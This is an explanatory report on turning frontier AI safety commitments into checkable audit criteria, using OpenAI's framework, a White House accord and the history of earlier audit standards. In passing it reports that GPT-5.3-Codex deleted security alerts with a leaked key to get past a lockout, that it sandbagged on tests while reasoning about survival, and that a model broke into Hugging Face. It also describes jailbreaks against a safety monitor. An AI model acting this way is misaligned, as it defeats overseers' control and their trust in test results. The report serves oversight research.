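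Avani Desai (2026), head of the assessment firm Schellman, notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry out assessments, but the omissions are real, and the Illinois Act addresses at least some of them.

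Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Act if the state finds the two substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. The accord seems unlikely to qualify because it imposes no legal requirement.

In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which cover the original signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

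| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| The end of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety<br>Engage an outside auditor<br>Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| The end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls<br>Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

An outsider can easily check most of these dates if the companies publish what they have done. But the dates are of little use for checking the audits, which have no completion date. Each company will write its own minimum standards. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards and best practices, and according to the accord, laws or regulations might eventually codify its measures.

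The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will use. The company may want the auditor to help write them, since few other people will have thought as hard about what can be tested. Desai warns that an audit firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. An auditor who doesn't help with the drafting keeps that independence but may receive standards too vague to test.

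## How can a safety framework's wording be turned into checkable criteria?

A developer can make many of its safety commitments checkable by stating in advance what an auditor would otherwise have to guess. The limits in a nuclear plant's licence offer a good format, because each one states when it applies and what staff must do if the plant fails to meet it. This format suits duties such as monitoring a model. It is harder to use for a threshold that depends on measuring what a model can do, and it can mislead when the commitment is to have "sufficient" safeguards.

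### Seven steps

| Step | What the text should settle | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the commitment | One duty per clause, which the company can keep or break separately from the others | Separate numbered limits |
| 2. Define the terms | What each important word includes and excludes | Definitions |
| 3. State when it applies | Which models, uses and dates it covers | Applicability |
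| 4. Fix the required condition | What must be true while it applies | Limiting condition for operation |
| 5. Name the evidence and test interval | Which records or tests count, and how often staff must produce them | Surveillance requirement |
| 6. State the action and deadline | What staff must do if the condition fails, and how soon | Required action and completion time |
| 7. Control exceptions and changes | Who may waive or rewrite the clause | Licence amendment |

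Splitting a commitment also reveals sentences that impose no duty, so an auditor could never find a breach of them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its training runs in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity that prompted it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the target as 30 minutes from the activity itself. Suppose a model tries to steal a password at 10:00,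 the system surfaces this at 10:50, and staff receive an alert at 11:10. The alert is ten minutes early under OpenAI's wording but 40 minutes late under Constantin's.

Before adopting a clause, the developer can ask two reviewers to apply it separately to the same past releases. If their verdicts differ, the wording probably needs more work.

### Three readings of OpenAI's clause

OpenAI described the capability levels in its 2025 framework as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". One of those commitments was the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

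The clause is part of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, one column lists what OpenAI requires, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears instead in the adjacent column, which describes the risk.

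The Midas Project's reading follows the requirements column, which doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading follows the risk column, since misalignment safeguards address a danger that the table links to autonomy. Appendix C.2 supports a third reading, in which the clause covers every High model but OpenAI can satisfy it by proving that a model isn't autonomous. The appendix lets OpenAI meet the standard by establishing one or more of five claims, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously.

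The table shows what each reading requires before large-scale internal use.

| Reading | Tests show autonomy | Tests show no autonomy | Tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability is enough | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| The model must also be autonomous | Safeguards | Nothing | Unclear |
| High capability is enough, but proof of no autonomy satisfies the clause | Other safeguards | Nothing more | Other safeguards |

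The last column matters most, because OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says only that the company did not yet have evidence that the model had autonomy. That might be enough on OpenAI's own reading, but it would fall short under Appendix C.2, which calls for tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously.

The clause also doesn't define "large-scale", so an auditor wouldn't know whether access for 50 employees counts. Because it concerns internal use, the relevant date is when that use became large-scale, which could be well before the public launch.

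A separate table in the framework requires a "misalignment" safeguards report on any model with High capability in a tracked category. This requirement is in the row for long-range autonomy, so people could have the same argument about whether it covers models without that ability. The answer would matter because OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, was not adequate for such a report.

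At least one reader noticed the problem long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, lists misalignment safeguards, qualified with "probably", among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability.

### The clause as an operating limit

The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not OpenAI's text. It uses OpenAI's reading but treats a model as autonomous until a valid test shows otherwise.

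| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Definitions | A High cyber model is one that the company has classified as High in cybersecurity or is treating as High.<br>Large-scale internal use means access for more than 100 staff, or more than 1,000 sessions in any seven days.<br>A model is autonomous unless a valid run of the named autonomy test in the past 30 days scored below the stated limit. |
| When it applies | An autonomous High cyber model is in large-scale internal use. |
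| Required condition | (a) A monitor checks every session in which the model uses tools, and blocks at least 190 of 200 staged forbidden actions.<br>(b) A signed misalignment safeguards report covers this version of the model. |
| Evidence | Staff compare the session log with the monitor's log every day, and stage the forbidden actions every seven days. |
| If (a) fails | Restore it within 4 hours of discovery. Otherwise, suspend large-scale use within a further 2 hours. |
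| If (b) fails | Suspend large-scale use within 24 hours of discovery. |
| Exceptions | The chair of the board's safety committee may grant one in writing, for up to 72 hours. |
| Changes | An outside reviewer must approve any change that loosens this limit before it takes effect. |

Suppose the session log for Monday shows 12,400 sessions with tools and the monitor's log shows 12,150. The monitor missed 250 sessions, or 2%, so condition (a) has failed. Staff discover this at 09:00 on Tuesday. They have until 13:00 to restore full coverage and, if they can't, until 15:00 to suspend large-scale use. The company has complied if coverage returns at 14:00, but is in breach if it returns at 16:00 and the model was in large-scale use throughout. Two auditors with the same logs should agree on this. Staff have to compare the logs every day, so they can't delay the deadline for long by failing to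 look.

The auditors could still argue about whether the criteria are adequate. They might say that the monitor should block 199 of the 200 staged actions, or that those actions are nothing like what a real model would try. The developer should therefore publish its reason for each number, as nuclear operators do in the Bases for their limits.

The limit also would not help if the company wrongly classified a model as less capable. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. This covers far more activity, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

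### Measuring help for a novice

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is harder to turn into a checkable criterion. A model reaches it by giving a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which researchers often call uplift, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, but it doesn't define "meaningful".

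A numeric criterion would have to include a task, a group of people to attempt it, a comparison group, a minimum effect and a rule for uncertain results. Testers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they need a harmless task that takes similar skills.

In a hypothetical trial, 80 biology students who have never worked in a virology laboratory have five days to grow a harmless virus. Half use a version of the AI model that doesn't refuse requests, and half use only the tools available in 2021. The company has decided beforehand that the model's help is meaningful if it raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.

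With the model, 14 of 40 students succeed (35%), compared with 8 of 40 without it (20%). The difference is 15 points, which is above the threshold. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. Here it is √(0.35 × 0.65/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/40), or about 9.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −4 to 34 points. The model might therefore give no help at all, or more than three times the amount that the company considers meaningful.

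The verdict depends on a rule that the word "meaningful" doesn't supply:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The best estimate must be at least 10 points | Threshold reached |
| The whole interval must be above 10 points | Not reached |
| The company must assume the threshold is reached unless the whole interval is below 10 points | Reached |

A larger trial would help, but it might need many more students. If 20% of students succeeded with or without the model, the company would need about 250 in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point effect.

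The biology tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card are cheaper and faster than a trial, but they measure what the model knows rather than what a novice could do with its help. They ask the model difficult laboratory questions and mostly compare its answers with those of experts. In one test, the warning level is the 80th percentile score of 12 experts, 36.4%, and replacing a few of those experts could have changed it considerably. Every model scored below the median expert in another test and above the median in a third. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

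### How reliable are the tests?

Adding participants reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct a test that consistently underestimates a model. Under OpenAI's framework, any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a company needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

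A test result can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, which simulates attacks on a computer network, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so it could easily pass a scenario in one test and fail it in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, but it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular used to test it.

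Faults in the test can also change the result. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms and the system locked it out. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the task. A strict tester might discard the first result, but a real network could contain the same mistake.

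A model may also hold back deliberately (sandbagging). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain it. It sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, but if a model held back in the student trial, the measured help would be too small no matter how many students took part.

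Some problems appear only in use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. Staff discovered this because they had limited and monitored the model's internal use, and they then wrote new tests based on what they saw. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that doubts about the science of safety testing and the independence of outside evaluators extend beyond one company.

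A threshold clause should therefore define a valid test as well as a passing score. It could require testers to use the strongest available tools and settings, report every attempt, and examine the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised it was being tested. If a test is invalid, the clause could require the company to assume that the model has reached the threshold.

### When are safeguards sufficient?

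Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One way to make this exact would be to set a minimum for how long it takes experts to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests.

The system card shows why such a number could mislead. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 1,375 hours on the monitor that OpenAI planned to use with GPT-5.3-Codex. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, an average of one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about 10 hours. Under a 100-hour rule, the safeguards would have passed the first exercise and failed the second.

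The exercises differed. The red-teamers worked with earlier models, and the Institute's jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the test requests when it could retry each up to 200 times. But OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups of red-teamers took less time, so a company could meet the 100-hour rule by hiring less skilled ones.

Detection rates have a similar problem, because they depend on how difficult the test examples are. The monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts in a deliberately difficult test set. It would score higher on an easier set without making users any safer.

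One alternative is to grade the gaps that testers find, as auditors do when they decide whether a flaw in financial controls is a material weakness. An illustrative scale for AI safeguards might be:

| Grade | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor gap | Other safeguards would reliably stop the same misuse | Fix it by an agreed date |
| Serious gap | Only one other safeguard would stop it | Inform the board's safety committee before release |
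| Critical gap | There is a reasonable possibility that someone could cause severe harm before the company stopped them | Do not release |

OpenAI already defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Reviewers would still have to judge what counts as a reasonable possibility. A shared collection of past decisions would help them judge this consistently.

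A safety case asks for more. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The method is already common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-5.3-Codex could form the outline of one:

1. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find.
2. Monitoring will catch many of the people who find one.
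3. The company will learn of jailbreaks that become public and fix them quickly.

Experts can then challenge each claim separately. They could dispute the first by citing the Institute's ten hours, and the second by pointing out that about 63% of the prompts the monitor flagged in the difficult test were not dangerous. OpenAI warns that false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers. The experts might still disagree about the conclusion, but readers could see where and why.

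*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is "acceptably safe", but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer's own staff will also usually write the case, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed countering this by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. According to 卜's report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run,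 and auditors should get enough access to verify the case.

An auditor can check whether the dissent report existed before the run, whether the training team answered each point, and whether the right leaders signed. These checks don't establish that the safeguards were sufficient, but they make a careless decision easier to detect.

A company could also require written reasons for accepting a risk without requiring a full safety case. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found need not block the launch, citing the nature of the jailbreaks and its other safeguards. It said it would fix the jailbreaks. A stricter rule would require the company to record, for each known weakness, why it accepted the risk, the best evidence against that decision, who would fix the weakness and by when.

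Reviewers also need some independence from whoever makes the decision. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision on a release, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### Grading existing commitments

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares whole frameworks and describes what they have in common, such as provisions for updating the policy as understanding of the risks improves. This kind of comparison can reveal that a framework omits a topic. It is less useful to an auditor, because one developer's wording can be much easier to check than another's even when both cover the same topic.

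The seven steps can serve as a rubric for individual clauses. The table applies them to the disputed clause and to the monitoring rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

| Step | Clause on misalignment safeguards | Monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single duty | Yes | No, it combines monitoring, alerts and pauses |
| Defined terms | No, "large-scale" is open | Partly, with examples of concerning behaviour |
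| When it applies | Disputed | Mostly clear |
| Required condition | Examples only | Yes, monitoring must run |
| Evidence and interval | Examples only | No |
| Action and deadline | No | Partly, staff "are expected to pause" if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes |
| Exceptions and changes | Only the process for the whole framework | No |

Adding up these grades into a single score would be a mistake, because a clause that meets six of the steps can still be useless if nobody knows when it applies. The grades are judgments, so two people should assign them separately and compare the results.

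The monitoring rule is much closer to an operating limit than the older clause, and other recent OpenAI commitments are even more definite. 卜 reports that under the September guidelines a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI's research workloads now stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, which an auditor could time.

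Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of an outside compliance review. A company whose clauses are mostly vague might begin with a minimalist review of the few that are specific enough to check.

Internal auditors could do some of the rewriting and checking before outsiders arrive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of internal audit by how quickly their findings go out of date. Findings about a model's abilities and refusals go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new techniques. These findings also cost the most to produce. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who can approve or stop a release last longest. This suggests testing each type of clause at a different interval. A company might test a monitor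 every week but review the committee's powers once a year.

### Gaming and outdated rules

A developer could try to game the illustrative limit by giving exactly 100 staff access to a model, or by training its monitor on the 200 staged actions. Counting sessions as well as staff makes the first trick less useful. An outside tester could prevent the second by choosing new actions each week and keeping them secret. The framework could also ban arranging internal use to get around the limit. Auditors would then have to judge the developer's motives, but only when something looked suspicious.

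Precise rules can also become outdated quickly. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 because the text, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The 2025 version set no safeguards for models at the Critical level, the level above High. OpenAI said in that version that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

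On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It kept many Astra workloads paused but let others run under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on 1 September. An auditor would have to decide whether the duty to halt began when OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, and whether the new controls amounted to the missing safeguards.

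The framework promises a review at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues note that major models appear about every 110 days, so a year could cover three releases. A better rule would require a review before each major release, after any serious incident, and whenever models start to pass nearly every task in a test. If the company missed a review, it could lose the right to approve new releases under that clause until it completed it. Fixing known faults needs a deadline too. In February 2026, OpenAI promised clearer wording for the disputed clause in future versions, but gave no date.

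Independent approval of changes to a framework would make it harder for a developer to weaken a rule just before it became inconvenient. Requiring approval for every change could delay urgent improvements, so the developer should be free to tighten a rule immediately. It should need approval to loosen a rule or to make a change that is hard to classify, such as replacing an old test with a new one. The reviewer should publish the reasons for its decisions, particularly if the developer pays for the review.

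Better wording may not fix the underlying problem. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes the resignation of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Robinson blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, and says that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. A written limit gives staff a reason to stop a run, but people in a hurry may come to sign off without a careful review. Auditors could look for signs of this in the records, such as dissent reports that never contain a serious objection or a veto that nobody has used.

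## Must AI audits wait for agreed standards?

A developer can reword its own framework in months, but agreeing on criteria for a whole industry has usually taken ten years or more. AI audits will start sooner. The companies in the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. People disagree about whether these audits are premature and whether anyone could write good standards without doing some audits first.

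### How long did earlier standards take?

The table compares the five earlier cases. Accounting principles and auditing procedures have separate rows because they developed at such different speeds.

| Case | Prompting event | First usable criteria | Mature criteria | Years from event to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles | Stock market crash, 1929 | Committee bulletins, 1939 | FASB, 1973 | 44 |
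| Auditing procedures | McKesson & Robbins fraud, 1938 | Rules on inventories and receivables, 1939 | General auditing standards, 1948 | 10 |
| Boilers | Brockton explosion, 1905 | Massachusetts rules, 1907 | First ASME code, 1915 | 10 |
| Nuclear technical specifications | Federal rule, 1968 | Standard specifications, 1970s | Criteria for their scope, 1995 | 27 |
| Internal controls | Treadway Commission, 1985 | COSO framework, 1992 | Auditing Standard No. 5, 2007 | 22 |
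| Sustainability reports | No single event | GRI, 2000 | ISSB standards, 2023, and ISSA 5000, from December 2026 | About 26 from the first criteria |

These intervals are a poor guide to how long AI standards will take, partly because they depend on the chosen start date. Boiler standards took ten years from the Brockton explosion, but 49 from the founding of the insurer Hartford in 1866. The end dates are debatable too, since one could choose 1921, when the National Board began licensing boiler inspectors, instead of 1915. The table would also omit any industry that never agreed on standards.

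Scandals also speed up the setting of standards. The accountants' institute approved new audit procedures five months after the McKesson fraud came to light, whereas the NRC put off sorting out its technical specifications in the 1980s partly because it had more urgent work. A serious AI accident could lead to new rules just as quickly, but they might cover only that kind of accident, much as the 1939 procedures dealt with inventories and receivables, the two items McKesson had faked.

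The biggest difference is that AI changes faster than boilers did. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out that ChatGPT switched to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year, and argue that an audit standard written for its first version would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. If a major model continues to appear about every 110 days, about 33 would appear in ten years. But AI auditors can borrow methods that earlier industries had to invent for gathering evidence, testing controls and arguing that a system is safe.

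### Do audits without criteria give false comfort?

An audit can do harm if readers overestimate what it shows. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against stated controls but would need to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research ties to the developers.

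Both columnists co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the profession they want. They don't regard the lack of such a profession as a flaw in the law or ask Illinois to wait. But *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that several technology trade groups called the audits premature because certified auditors, methods and safety standards were lacking. The Center replies that the 2028 start leaves enough time to prepare. That is about 18 months after the governor's signature. Accountants moved faster in 1939, but many already carried out the checks that became compulsory.

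AI auditors have less to draw on in the research literature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published work on audits of whole AI systems, not single components. More than 66% of the audits were only proposals or concepts, and over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

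Weak rules can also encourage weak audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's bias audit law gives auditors a reason to meet only its minimum requirements for independence. This risks "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it should prevent.

The McKesson case supports this worry, because the audits that missed the fraud had largely followed the customary procedures. But written criteria don't remove the problem, since the Karachi garment factory had a certificate under a published labour standard three weeks before its fire.

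The history of American accounting is also a reason not to wait. New York licensed accountants from 1896, and thousands were in practice before the profession made inventory checks compulsory in 1939. Practitioners wrote those rules, and probably no one else could have. American accounting is therefore an exception to the sequence that Malackowski and Malackowski say "never varies", in which a technology arrives, someone finds a way to measure it, and a profession forms around the measurement.

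### Can practice come first?

Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could start with modest outside reviews and make them more thorough as they gain experience. The table summarises their three designs. The "Big Four" are the largest accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
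| Evidence | High-level documents, such as board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and model tests |
| Method | Judge the framework as written | Test a short set of controls | Test a detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more areas |
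| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Before a reviewer can test controls, someone has to turn each commitment into specific tasks. If a framework promises that a model's safety case will stay accurate after release, for example, the controls might require two named people to monitor it, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each new release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any that staff did not carry out. The company then has draft criteria that it can use again the next year.

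Under the minimalist design, outsiders would learn only that an accounting firm had looked at some high-level documents, not what it found. The company could also schedule the review for a time when its records looked good. The review might still be useful practice for managers, but a company that advertised it as proof of safety would create the false comfort that critics fear.

Brundage and colleagues focus on how thoroughly the auditor looks. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with costs that they call very uncertain.

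| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, decision records and staff across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
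| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

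The levels measure confidence in a finding, but they don't define what a developer has to do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Several years of full access would not show an auditor what "sufficient" safeguards are, but the auditor could use it to settle many questions of fact, such as whether a company conducted an undisclosed training run.

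Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something close to AAL-3 in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports two objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warns that auditors will find it hard to criticise colleagues they drink with on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

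Earlier industries learned from practice. Hartford had inspected boilers for 22 years when it developed construction standards in 1888, and ASME's code followed 27 years later. But experience alone doesn't improve practice. After five more years of experience, limited assurance still made up 83% of sustainability assurance. Boiler inspection and financial auditing improved when a state or the SEC had the power to require it, usually after a disaster. AI companies that begin with a minimalist review may therefore go no further unless someone with authority requires more.

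### Could early rules lock in weak practice?

Manheim and colleagues want audit standards but argue against fixed ones. Companies are tempted to get as close to a numerical limit as they can. Test questions included in a standard may leak into a model's training data and make later scores meaningless. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need freedom to choose their methods and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

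An early standard can lock in weak practice. Some historians think the audit guide of 1917 lowered standards, and the British lifeboat table went unchanged for 18 years while ships outgrew it. The boiler code aged better because ASME kept revising it and answered questions about unclear wording. An early standard is less likely to lock in weak practice if the body that writes it has the duty and the money to revise it.

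Another objection is that early rules favour established companies. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter article *Auditing The Unauditable* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law because it codifies what they already do and burdens their challengers. Both companies did endorse it, but the audit fee is unlikely to stop a serious rival. Even for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $600,000 audit would cost only 0.12% of revenue. The burden would be heavier if legislators lowered the threshold, because some audit costs are the same for companies of any size.

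The wording of the criteria could protect incumbents more than the fee does. If a standard copied one developer's way of testing for dangerous abilities, a competitor with a better method would fail the audit. Manheim and colleagues suggest combining broad principles with rules that are easy to revise. For example, a company might have to disclose how it tests its models without having to use a particular test.

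### What can an auditor report now?

An auditor can avoid much of the false comfort by reporting facts and giving no overall opinion. Accountants already do this in "agreed-upon procedures", where the auditor and client settle on a list of checks and the auditor carries them out and reports the results. Readers draw their own conclusions, so nobody needs criteria for judging the framework as a whole.

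Manheim and colleagues make a similar distinction with a financial example. An audit can succeed even if it shows that a company owes more than it owns and may be insolvent. An AI audit could likewise establish whether outside experts tried to break a model's safeguards and what they did not test, while lawmakers decide whether to require such tests.

Homewood and colleagues note that when a clause is too vague to test, the reviewer can report being unable to determine whether the company complied. They also suggest requiring reviewers to list every commitment that needs clearer wording. The table gives invented findings from such an audit.

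| Type of finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreed procedure | For 11 of the 12 models released this year, the version that staff tested was the version that customers received. |
| Other fact | Outside testers spent 300 hours on the newest model but never tested it with web access. |
| Gap in the text | The framework requires extra safeguards for "large-scale" internal use but doesn't define the term. The model had 400 internal users. |

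None of these findings shows that the models are safe. A company could also agree only to checks it expected to pass, so it should publish the full list of checks and let the auditor add to it. If several auditors published the gaps they found, a standards body could see which terms it most needed to define.

Researchers differ on how auditors should treat faults that a company repairs during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with the company and let it fix problems before the auditors publish. Manheim and colleagues think auditors should still report those problems, because a company that relies on its auditor to find dangers has already failed to build a safe system. Auditors could satisfy both groups by describing the fault and its repair, which would also help other developers know what to look for.

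### Who should write the criteria, and who should pay?

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would work openly and keep revising its guidance. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would take part, and the board would not belong to any single government. The proposal leaves the board's funding and structure for those groups to decide.

Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards for AI, which define what developers must do, from standards for audits, which define how auditors must work. A board that wrote only audit standards would leave AI roughly where accounting was in 1948, with agreed auditing standards but no settled accounting principles. They also want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before release, which would be a start on standards for developers.

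Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit body similar to the PCAOB. A government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing, to limit the influence of any one government or industry. The body could also have second auditors repeat some audits with the same access. This would directly measure how often auditors agree, which nobody yet knows for AI safety frameworks.

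A competing proposal would let private verifiers write the technical standards. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, summarizes the case made by supporters such as Dean Ball, who calls a version of the proposal "private governance". They argue that verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition would make them keep their standards current. The Institute fears that competition may also reward leniency if developers choose their verifiers. Competition could have the same effect among American auditors before 1933.

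Today, AI assessors depend mostly on philanthropy and on payments from the developers themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, among other options. Investors could also press for audits:

- **Insurers** had a reason to inspect boilers strictly, because they paid for the damage. Explosions were common enough for them to estimate the risk, but AI catastrophes have no such record.
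- **Investors** may want audits to avoid unknown risks. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage suggests that AI companies that sell shares to the public could face lawsuits if they failed to hire auditors. But investors care mainly about their own losses, and a catastrophe could hurt many other people.
- **A levy on developers** would let someone else choose the auditor. A charge of 0.2% of revenue would raise $1 million from a company at the Illinois threshold, or about the price of the cheapest AAL-2 audit. The FASB already gets compulsory fees from companies that issue securities.

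There is little evidence on which of these works best. A levy seems the most promising for severe risks, because it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe and the developer can't withhold payment from a strict auditor.

### Could automation shorten the path?

Software could make some audits faster and cheaper. Brundage and colleagues want automatic checks on whatever changes most often, such as how a model behaves for customers. If staff switched off a safety filter in March and restored it in November, a daily check would catch the gap, but a December audit might miss it.

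AI could also help write criteria. A standards body could use several models to apply a draft clause to a hundred past releases, then rewrite the clause wherever the results differed. Human reviewers would still need to check a sample of the results, because models with similar training may misapply the clause in the same way.

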